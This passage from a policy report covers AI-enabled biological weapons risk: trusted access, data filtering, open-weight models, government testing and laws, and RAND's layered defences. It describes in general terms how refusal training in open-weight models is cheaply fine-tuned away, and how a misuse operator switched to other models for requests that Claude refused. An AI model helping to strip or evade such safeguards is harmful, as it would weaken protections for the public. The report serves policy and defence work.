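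GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 percent of questions on the test of biological risk knowledge, compared with 29.2 percent for Astra. The previous Rosalind model refused only 1.8 percent, so approved scientists now face more refusals, even though the new model is more capable. OpenAI says that GPT-Rosalind-6 still rejects requests to make biological weapons.

Anthropic runs a similar programme for Mythos 5, and Google DeepMind is looking to provide trusted access to its Gemini models through a new British government laboratory, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These programmes should work well against cults and lone attackers, who would struggle to pose as an established laboratory. They protect much less against an insider, whose employer may pass every check. They also favour large institutions over independent researchers and small laboratories, which may lack the staff to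 complete the checks or may work in countries the developer does not serve.

### Removing hazardous training data

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by removing certain scientific papers and other documents from its training data. This has an advantage over training the model to refuse, because a model that refuses still has the knowledge, and someone may find a way to extract it.

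In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models on data from which they had filtered material relevant to biological threats. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated tasks. The models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text, far more than earlier protections had withstood.

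However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. A model that can search the web or read a user's documents could recover much of what the filter removed. Filtering may also work less well on larger models, which could infer the missing facts from the other biology they learned. Removing more data would make a model less useful for medicine, as a stricter classifier does. Filtering is therefore most useful as an extra safeguard, particularly for models whose developers cannot apply any of the others after release.

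### Open-weight models

Classifiers and account monitoring depend on the company's servers, so they don't apply when somebody downloads an open-weight model and runs it elsewhere. Refusal training remains in the weights, but a user can weaken it by training the model further on compliant answers. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues showed in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023) that this was already cheap and easy for a leading open model of the time.

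The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in overall ability. If the same gap applied to biology, safeguards on a closed model would delay access to its abilities by only that long. The gap in biology could be larger or smaller, because an overall score combines many subjects and developers differ in how much biological data they use. A short delay could still help if governments and companies used it to strengthen screening or prepare vaccines.

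Developers of open-weight models have disclosed little about the risk. Meta said in 2025 that it had tested whether Llama 4 helped novices with biological weapons, but it gave no results. The Chinese company DeepSeek appears to have published nothing about tests for biological threats. This leaves outsiders to do the kind of testing that Anthropic and OpenAI do before release, though a lack of published tests does not make a model dangerous.

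Open models make that outside work easier. Independent researchers can examine them without asking permission, remove their safeguards to measure their real abilities, and repeat one another's experiments. Hospitals can run open models without sending patient data to a company. Scientists can use them when a closed model's filters block legitimate questions, or when American companies do not serve their country. Open models also prevent a few companies from deciding alone who may use a powerful scientific tool.

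These benefits are substantial, and they probably outweigh the biological risk for a model that adds little to what is already on the internet. The case for release is weaker if the model could help novices make a weapon, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public. When a developer cannot rule out that danger, the decision is harder for an open-weight model than for a closed one. The developer of a closed model can apply safeguards as a precaution and relax them if later trials are reassuring, but an open-weight developer has to decide whether to release the weights before those trials are finished.

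## How far does government oversight lag behind the models?

Mouton and colleagues did RAND's study partly because AI often develops faster than governments can oversee it. The lead among AI models has been changing about every seven weeks, while a careful study takes around six months or more to appear. The European Union took more than five years to go from proposing an AI law to having enforceable duties on general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* noted on 4 December 2026 that no US federal law requires developers to evaluate a model's risks before releasing it.

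### Models, studies and laws

Epoch AI combines many test results into one index of models' overall ability. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead on it changed hands 17 times, or once every 50 days on average. That pace overstates how fast the biological danger grows, because a new leading model may be only slightly better than the last and the index covers many subjects. But models have improved in biology too, as their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test show.

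Studies of how people use the models are slower. RAND tested models from the summer of 2023 and published its full results in January 2024. Active Site tested models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026, when the newest of them was six months old. At the rate seen in Epoch's index, the top-ranked model would change three or four times in six months.

Written tests can also take a long time to build. Scale AI, a company that makes tests for AI systems, announced a partnership with the US government's AI testing centre in February 2025. Their first benchmark, DualChem, covers chemistry and appeared 20 months later, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But testers can run an existing test on a new model quickly. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra and reported its findings in 18 days. Governments can therefore measure a model's knowledge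 within weeks, but may wait half a year or more to learn whether it helps people carry out tasks.

Laws vary even more.

| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | n/a | October 2023 | Company reports due from January 2024; revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | April 2021 | Mid-2024 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
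| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 |
| US FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Not passed | n/a |

The 64-month figure for Europe somewhat overstates the delay, because the 2021 proposal predated ChatGPT and contained no duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those during the negotiations. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, enforceable duties took 45 months. California took only a year, so a legislature can act faster than researchers can organise and publish a large trial. The US executive order took effect fastest, but a new president revoked it by signing another order.

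### US federal policy since 2023

President Biden signed that order on 30 October 2023, two weeks after RAND published its preliminary findings. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use biological weapons. A model met the definition even if safeguards kept users from accessing its dangerous abilities (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023).

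The order required developers to tell the government about their training plans, the security of their models and the results of their red-team tests. Until official testing guidance was ready, they also had to report the results of any tests of whether a model made it easier for nonstate actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons. A company that had run no such test had nothing to report on this point, and the order did not let the government stop a release.

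Until officials set a better rule, the duties covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The lower threshold covered some biological design tools, which need far less computing than a leading LLM. The amount of computing used in training is an imperfect measure of danger, but officials can check it before anyone has tested the model.

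On 29 January 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) described the reporting as about to begin. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. No US measure that has taken effect since then sets a separate threshold for biological models.

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify based on their hacking ability, and the order does not mention biology. It also states that nothing in the section on the framework authorises mandatory licensing.

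The administration finalised its voluntary AI testing framework in August as a test of hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It did not publish the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the framework. This gap may be small in practice because the strongest models are often good at both, but the order does not instruct testers to look for biological risk.

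The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 addressed biology again. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The six signing companies promised to monitor their models' abilities in areas including biosecurity, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and report to an independent committee of the board.

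Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company with weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as it intended. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could make the same promise and check it in very different ways. The accord is not legally enforceable, although its signatories accept that it may make sense to turn its steps into law later.

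### What the EU and the states require

| Measure | Biological testing | Outside audit | Disclosure | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Not required, but results reportable | No | To the government | No penalty in the order itself |
| EU AI Act | Required as part of testing for systemic risks | Not in the Act; expected in many cases under a voluntary code | Mainly to the European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
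| California's SB 53 | Company assesses catastrophic risk by its own published method | No | To the public, with serious incidents reported to the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | No | To the public, with serious incidents reported to the state | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord of 2026 | Monitoring of biosecurity capabilities | Yes | To the company's board | No legal penalty |

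The EU's AI Act is the strongest of these laws. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the 2023 US threshold. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others.

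Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers under the AI Act and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers of models put on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and by then many users will have moved to newer models. The duties extend to open-weight models that pose systemic risk, but withdrawing one would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Most biological design tools fall outside the rules because they aren't general-purpose models.

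California's law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law lists expert-level help with a biological weapon as one of the causes. Researchers have no threshold for a "large-scale" attack, but California has in effect set one, well above any death toll in RAND's 50-year record.

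Because companies write their own plans, a developer can set low standards and comply by meeting them. But the law does make public promises enforceable. If a company publishes a threshold for biological risk and then ignores it, California can seek a penalty, whereas previously the main consequence would have been embarrassment. New York takes a similar approach.

Illinois also has a frontier safety law, and Congress may replace it along with those of California and New York. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would also bring the three state laws under federal control, according to the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's authors.

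An earlier draft from the same authors used almost the same definition of catastrophic risk as California. It would have gone further by requiring licensed auditors to inspect large developers every six months and allowing penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The bill as introduced includes independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

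The Trump administration has been trying to limit state AI regulation even without a new law. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that a December 2025 order told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding some funds. Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would override state laws. Unlike the accord, the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

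Federal duties on biological testing are unlikely to take effect soon, even though Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January, and most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than itself, and that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

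Congress has plenty of legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), has a 15-page appendix of them.

### What government testers can and cannot do

The US testing centre began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its main work has stayed much the same. It evaluates leading models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

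In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. CAISI has better access than most outside researchers. Developers often give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and its testers can work in classified settings and bring in experts from other agencies.

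Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. They are still voluntary, and the centre cannot demand a model, order a company to fix it or delay its release. Congress has not formally authorised the centre either, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes, so an administration could reorganise it without new legislation.

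Leadership of the US AI testing centre has been unstable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, says that his successor left within months and that the centre has stopped publishing its regular assessments. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would make that move. A White House official said this would bring them closer to decisions on AI. Critics quoted by HeadTopics fear political influence over the centre's findings.

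HeadTopics puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year. If that is right, five trials the size of Active Site's, at $1.9 million each, would use almost all of it. The House draft would have authorised $100 million a year, and two such trials annually would have used about 4% of that.

DualChem is a set of 600 expert-written questions about chemistry with both peaceful and harmful uses. Scale ran it on about 30 leading models, which were right about half the time, with the best reaching about 67 percent. The models often answered questions they had identified as possibly dual use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. This finding is useful for assessing safeguards. But the test has no novices or control group, so it cannot directly measure how much a novice gains, although Scale describes it as doing so.

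DualChem covers chemistry, which the government chose as the first subject, so it adds little to what officials know about biology. NIST, the centre's parent agency, runs a consortium with a task group on chemical and biological security, but it had published no record of the consortium's earlier meetings, goals or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

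The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, also tests whether leading models can help with chemical and biological misuse, often before release, and tries to get round their safeguards. HeadTopics reports that it has considerably more money than its US counterpart. It too relies on companies' cooperation, and no UK law allows it to block a release. A developer may still act on its findings to fix a fault before the public learns of it, as OpenAI did when SecureBio found one in GPT-6.2 Astra.

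### Should governments act before there is proof?

The evidence that AI has caused harm in this field is weak. The one large laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices from using AI, and no confirmed case links AI to a biological attack. Restrictions already have a measurable downside, because strict filters also block harmless biology questions. A law encouraging every developer to adopt such filters would slow some medical research for a benefit that nobody has measured.

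Early rules may also write the wrong test into law. A biology test can soon become too easy for new models, and the computing thresholds in the US order and the EU Act differ by a factor of ten. Critics of regulation also cite competition, as when Erin Houchin, a Republican who co-sponsored the House draft, warned that separate state rules could make the United States fall behind China.

Supporters of early action reply that proof might come as an attack. *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, a Homeland Security Newswire digest of recent articles, cites an expert quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists who expects "a much more risky circumstance" within a year unless somebody intervenes. A bad rule is also easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous open-weight model, which nobody can recall. This argument is good but incomplete, because repealing a rule does not help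 a patient who died while it delayed a treatment.

Waiting for attacks would also be a very slow way to learn. ChatGPT has been available for four years without a known AI-enabled biological attack. If the chance of an attack were the same every year, four quiet years would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only annual chances above about 53 percent (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out an annual chance of 1 percent would take about 300 quiet years, so the absence of an attack is almost no reassurance about a rare catastrophe. The models have also changed so much in four years that experience with the early ones provides little evidence about those in use today.

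Not every precaution is worth its cost. Suppose an AI-assisted pandemic would cost $1 trillion and a rule would cost $20 million a year. If the rule reduced the annual chance of the pandemic by one in 10,000, it would save an expected $100 million a year and be well worth it. If it reduced the chance by one in a million, it would save only $1 million. Both reductions are far too small for any existing study to detect, so people who agree on all the published evidence can still disagree about whether the rule is worthwhile.

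Acting early is easiest to justify for rules that cost little and produce information, such as a duty to test models and report the results. If the risk turns out to be small, the results will help show that, and governments can then relax other restrictions. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman, told a conference in September that disclosure and outside auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent evaluators inside companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*. A company that already runs such tests would spend little more to comply, and might welcome one federal rule in place of several state ones.

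Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, accepts that detailed rules would soon be out of date. It supports the FRONTIER Act because the bill would set a general standard (adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk) and license competing verifiers to decide how to check compliance. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice. That threat would work well for frequent problems, but catastrophes are so rare that a careless verifier could keep a perfect record for decades. The government would therefore also need to inspect verifiers' methods.

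### Expertise and secrecy

Judging those methods requires people who understand both biology and the newest models, and many of them work for the developers. A government that hires them gains their expertise but may also take on conflicts of interest, and the dispute over Burns shows how quickly ties to the companies can end an appointment. A government that refuses to hire them may struggle to question what the companies report.

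Officials without their own evidence can also be swayed by a striking demonstration. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes to a White House briefing. They held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if someone assembled them properly, and he said a chatbot had supplied the recipe, according to a RAND commentary. The briefing did not show what the chatbot had added to his own expertise or whether a novice could have assembled the ingredients. Gryphon Scientific, the firm he founded, later worked on RAND's study, which had a much less dramatic result.

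Some of the evidence has to stay secret, both because it could help an attacker and because models may learn the answers to widely available tests and then score well without being more capable. Scale keeps DualChem's data private for the second reason. But secrecy also protects a company from criticism, and outsiders can't easily tell why a company is using it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions instead of verifiable evidence.

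Confidential review is a partial solution. SecureBio read the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published its own assessment, which it called the first external review of its kind. Readers still had to trust SecureBio, but it had not built the model and did not profit from its release. Anthropic agreed to the review voluntarily. A government that wanted the same for every leading model would need a legal right to see the evidence and enough qualified people to read it, and the United States so far has neither.

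## Which measures would reduce the risk, and against whom?

Better oversight of AI models would block only one route to an attack. Controls on access to models, data and materials are most promising against people with little money or training, but a government or a well-funded group can often get round them. Against these attackers, defenders also need to notice preparations early and contain any outbreak quickly. Every measure has drawbacks, and several would achieve little if only one country adopted them.

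### RAND's nine measures

RAND published *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* on 18 August 2026. Defence in depth means placing several safeguards along the path to an attack, so that someone who gets past one still faces the others. In its announcement, RAND (2026) describes nine measures, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Measures | What they involve | Main targets |
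|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information and AI tools | 3 | Include safeguards for open-source models and managed access to sensitive AI systems | People with few resources |
| Access to materials | 1 | Wider screening of products and customers | People with few resources |
| Detection of misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of AI use; sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments | Attackers who can get round access controls |
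| Deterrence | 3 | Early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | Well-funded groups and states |

To choose the measures, the researchers assessed how capable different types of attacker were at each step of developing a weapon, from the first idea to weaponisation. They then examined which steps each measure would make harder, according to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. This method helps identify wasted effort, such as relying on DNA screening to stop a state laboratory that makes its own DNA.

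RAND concludes that a lack of materials or information might defeat a lone individual, while a well-funded group or a state is more likely to respond to higher costs or a greater chance of being caught. Guerra says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that safeguards on models "might stop a lone actor" but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state programme. She thinks early detection and attribution might slow one.

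A wealthy doomsday cult does not fit this division well. Like a state, it could get around some access controls, but the threat of retaliation would do little to deter it. The most useful measures against such a group would reveal its preparations or reduce the number of people it can kill.

Police might do best to watch a group's scientists. Pandora Report's *Biodefense Goes Local, H5N1 Hits Mink Farms, and AI Reshapes Bioweapons Risk* (2026) describes Chris Quillen's doctoral research on chemical and biological terrorism, which found that scientists often propose weapons programmes themselves, choose the agents and largely determine whether the work succeeds. Quillen argues that governments focus too much on the leaders. If AI let groups work with fewer scientists, police would have fewer people to watch.

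RAND designed its strategy for extreme events, at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra puts confirmed COVID-19 deaths at about 7 million, so an event ten times as deadly would kill about 70 million people. California's threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The best measures may differ for events of such different sizes. Rapid outbreak response could save millions of lives in a pandemic, but a toxin might harm everyone it reached before health officials knew about it.

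Guerra said in the announcement that AI "is lowering" the barriers to biological attacks, but the report's summary uses the more cautious "might lower", which fits the planning and laboratory trials better. She also told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. RAND argues for acting now mainly because it expects some safeguards to need years of development and testing.

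### When several layers fail together

Suppose three checks each stop half of all attempts. If the checks fail independently, one attempt in eight gets past all three (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). But if the same trick defeats all of them, half of the attempts get through, and the second and third checks add nothing.

Most real cases would fall between the two. Suppose one attacker in five has credentials that satisfy every check, and the others pass any given check 37.5 percent of the time. On its own, each check would still stop half of all attackers, but 24 percent would get past all three.

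| Share of attackers who get through | One check | Three checks | Six checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks fail independently | 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| One attacker in five satisfies every check | 50% | 24% | 20% |
| The same gap defeats every check | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The middle row resembles the insider problem. An AI company, a data archive and a DNA supplier may all approve someone because of the same university job. More employment checks would not stop that person. A colleague who reports strange behaviour or a system that detects an unusual combination of orders might, because neither relies on credentials.

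Open-weight models create another shared gap. Guerra's team tested several and found them comparable in ability to frontier models, with safeguards that were cheap and easy to remove. A person with such a model avoids refusals, account checks and monitoring. RAND includes safeguards for open-source models among its nine measures, but Guerra says it is unclear whether developers will ever be able to make them tamper-resistant. Until they do, policy has to rely more on other measures, particularly checks on physical materials.

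### Tiered access to data and design tools

Restricting access to the most sensitive biological data could limit what future design tools can do. Drug companies already keep much of their data private. Guerra is more concerned about open data and tools from universities and research institutes. She proposes a tiered system in which most data would stay open, but only legitimate scientists could use the datasets most relevant to misuse. She would combine this with large projects to produce new data for medical research, so scientists could end up with more data overall.

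Human genome data provide a precedent for tiered access. Researchers often have to apply for sensitive genetic records and accept conditions on their use, which protects the people in the records while letting the research continue. The precedent is less reassuring about security, because a leaked copy of dangerous biological data could help any number of attackers, and nobody can recall data that people have already downloaded. Tiered access would therefore work best for new datasets whose owners chose the right tier before publication.

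Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a dedicated federal office to oversee biological data. They would expand access controls based on a dataset's sensitivity and require AI developers to disclose more about the biological data they use in training. Officials could then look for models trained on dangerous data instead of testing every model for every ability.

The main objection is that restrictions slow science. Suppose that approval takes four weeks and that 2 percent of biology projects need restricted data. The average delay across all projects would be only about half a day, but the affected projects would each wait the full four weeks. They would probably include work on vaccines and treatments for the most dangerous diseases, which matters most in an outbreak.

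Access would also be unequal. A large university can employ staff to handle applications and prove that its scientists are legitimate. An independent researcher, or a scientist in a country with few well-known institutions, may wait longer or be refused. Guerra wants scientists to help design the rules and says that safeguards will work only if they keep AI useful for beneficial research. Involving scientists would help with badly drawn categories, but someone would still have to decide which applicants to trust.

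Design tools could also keep a record of how they produced each sequence. A DNA supplier that receives an unfamiliar sequence cannot easily tell whether its designer was looking for a medicine or a toxin. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit trail that works across different tools. Each entry would contain a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so an entry that was later changed would no longer match the fingerprint in the next. A key held in the computer's hardware would sign the records, and a shared log would allow additions but no deletions.

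Such a trail could show that nobody had altered a design's history, but not that the designer's stated purpose was true. An attacker could also use a tool that keeps no records. The trail would therefore provide little protection unless suppliers gave extra scrutiny to sequences without one, which would penalise honest scientists who use older tools.

Berke and colleagues consider the technology mature. They see greater obstacles elsewhere: no organisation exists to run the system, the burden falls unevenly on researchers, and too few people are available to review the records. They recommend that policymakers settle how to govern the system before spending more on the technology, while groups of DNA suppliers try out voluntary submission.

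### Pooling warning signs

An attacker may consult several AI models, approach several DNA suppliers and buy equipment from different sellers. Each company sees one ambiguous event, and only someone who can see them all is likely to recognise the pattern. The operator in one of Anthropic's misuse cases partly did this, using other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. RAND therefore proposes that companies, agencies and governments share warning signs through a central system.

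Suppose 100 of 10 million customers are planning an attack. An AI company, a DNA supplier and an equipment seller each look for a different warning sign. Half of the attackers and 1 percent of everyone else show each sign. Any one company would flag 50 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, far too many to investigate. If the signs are independent, only 12 or 13 attackers and about 10 innocent people would show all three. Investigators could check a list that short, but it would miss seven out of eight attackers.

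In practice the signs would not be independent. A virologist who asks an AI model about viruses is also more likely to order viral DNA and specialised equipment. Suppose one in five innocent people who show the first sign also show the second, and one in five of those show the third. The list would then contain about 4,000 innocent people and the same 12 or 13 attackers. Pooling would still be much better than relying on one company, but most of the people on the list would be scientists doing their jobs.

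These scientists would lose the most privacy. Their conversations with an AI model may reveal unpublished ideas, commercial secrets or medical information, and one company could pass a false suspicion about them to another. Sharing only a short alert about a serious concern would expose less than sharing whole conversations, but would leave investigators with less evidence to clear someone. People who fear surveillance may move to open-weight models on their own computers, which would reduce what the system can detect.

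Technology can ease this conflict. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in an event RAND and NTI held at the 2025 AI Action Summit discussed developing access controls, secure computing and auditing together. Secure computing could let an analyst search for a pattern across several companies' records without any company seeing the others' customers. Auditing could show who had searched the records and why.

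Competition law can also discourage AI companies from warning each other about dangerous users. It limits the commercially sensitive information that rivals may exchange, to prevent them from dividing up customers or agreeing on prices. A warning about a dangerous user need not raise either problem, but a cautious company may share nothing if its lawyers are unsure. A shared blacklist could also shut an innocent customer out of the whole market. RAND includes legal clarification among the investments its strategy needs. A narrow legal permission to share specified signs of biological misuse, with a way for customers to appeal, would address both concerns better than a general exemption from competition law.

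A central system also needs an owner that companies and other governments would trust. An intelligence agency could combine the alerts with secret information, but foreign companies might refuse to send it anything. An industry body might attract more companies but could not arrest anyone. The system would also face the same shortage of qualified reviewers that Berke and colleagues identify for audit trails, so some alerts might go unread.

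### Preparedness as deterrence

Governments usually prepare for outbreaks to save lives once one has begun. RAND and the Belfer Center add that good preparation could also make an attack less attractive. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call this "deterrence by resilience", which aims to reduce an adversary's confidence that biological misuse would succeed, spread or bring a strategic advantage. They consider the older approaches of blocking attacks or threatening punishment increasingly insufficient on their own.

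Early warning matters most for a contagious disease. If infections double every five days, a health service that responds ten days earlier faces a quarter as many cases. Pandora Report describes how a tribal health organisation in Bethel, Alaska, detected influenza A in wastewater up to ten days before clinical data confirmed it. This shows that a small local organisation can run such a system, but this one knew which virus to look for, which it would not if the virus were new or altered.

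Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore recommend metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample without searching for a particular disease. They also recommend legal requirements for how much of the country the monitoring must cover and how quickly it must detect a threat. To pay for the monitoring, they propose a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund that would provide money over several years, release emergency funds automatically and match spending by state and local governments.

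Monitoring systems need steady funding because support for them is weakest when there is no outbreak. Grant funding from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had fallen by an estimated $5.8 billion since the previous year, according to Pandora Report. During a 2026 outbreak of cyclospora, a parasite that spreads through food, Michigan was tracking more than 12,000 cases while the national count was 145. The outbreak shows how badly local and national information can diverge, although it was a poor test of pandemic response because the parasite does not pass directly from person to person.

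The speed of a response depends on more than money and advanced technology. In 2026 Uganda detected an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola, in six days, notified the authorities in less than one and completed its early response within two more. The World Health Organization's targets for these steps are seven days, one day and seven days. Trained local staff and a practised chain of command can evidently produce a fast response without a national sequencing network like the one the Belfer Center wants to build.

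Attribution means establishing whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and where it came from. An attacker who expects to remain anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. For this reason, participants in a workshop on biological threats considered detection and attribution central to deterrence, according to CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They thought that most of the necessary technology existed, but that nobody had yet combined it into a working system.

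Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose turning FELIX, a research programme that looks for signs of engineering in genetic material, into a permanent government service. Such evidence could show that someone had altered an organism, but investigators would still need intelligence and ordinary police work to find out who. A mistaken accusation against a state could itself be dangerous.

Resilience deters only attackers who know about it and care how much it would limit the harm. A government planning an attack would probably study its enemy's vaccines and hospitals. A lone attacker might know nothing about them, or be satisfied with killing a few people and frightening many more. There is little direct evidence on how terrorists would react, because so few have tried to kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon.

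But preparedness can be justified even if it deters no attackers. Suppose that the annual chance of a natural pandemic is 2 percent, the chance of a deliberate one is 0.1 percent, and a monitoring system would prevent the same amount of damage in either. About 95 percent of the system's expected benefit would come from natural pandemics, so even people who think that AI adds almost nothing to the danger would have good reason to support it. Stricter filters on chatbots, by contrast, are justified only if the chatbots pose a risk.

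### Three programmes compared

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense added AI to its technology programme in July 2026, in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Atlantic Council, 2026). AI was the sixteenth priority on the commission's list, according to *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (Atlantic Council). The commission's proposals overlap with those of RAND and the Belfer Center, but the three organisations recommend somewhat different roles for governments.

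| | RAND | Belfer Center | Bipartisan Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organising idea | Match safeguards to types of attacker | Make attacks less likely to succeed or spread | Invest in defensive technology |
| AI models | Safeguards, managed access and real-time monitoring | Compulsory tests before release and monitoring afterwards | Investment in evaluation and safeguards |
| Materials | Wider screening of products and customers | Compulsory screening that considers what a sequence does | Screening that adapts to new threats |
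| Outbreaks | Early warning, attribution and rapid response | National monitoring, attribution, medical readiness and secure supply chains | Better surveillance, diagnostics, treatments and forensics |

The Belfer Center's programme is the broadest of the three and relies most on new laws. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would offset the costs of complying with regulation through tax credits, preference in government purchasing, some protection from lawsuits, and priority access to federal test facilities. The protection from lawsuits needs particular care, because a company that could earn it simply by commissioning an audit would have less reason to fix problems the auditor missed.

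The commission puts more emphasis on AI's value to defenders. The systems that raise the risk could also help scientists recognise an outbreak, trace its origin and develop treatments. But a treatment designed in a day may still need months of trials and manufacturing, so Sherwood-Randall and colleagues include clinical trials and reserve manufacturing capacity in their plans. They also propose moving some production of drugs and their ingredients to the United States or its partners, which would make supplies more secure but could raise prices.

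*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) provides a shorter list that tries to account for what is practical. It includes removing dangerous information from models, filtering what people can ask design tools to do, paying people who find faults in safeguards, and screening design records before making DNA. It also calls for enforcing the existing protections on materials and equipment. Such enforcement requires no new legal powers and would work whichever AI model an attacker had used.

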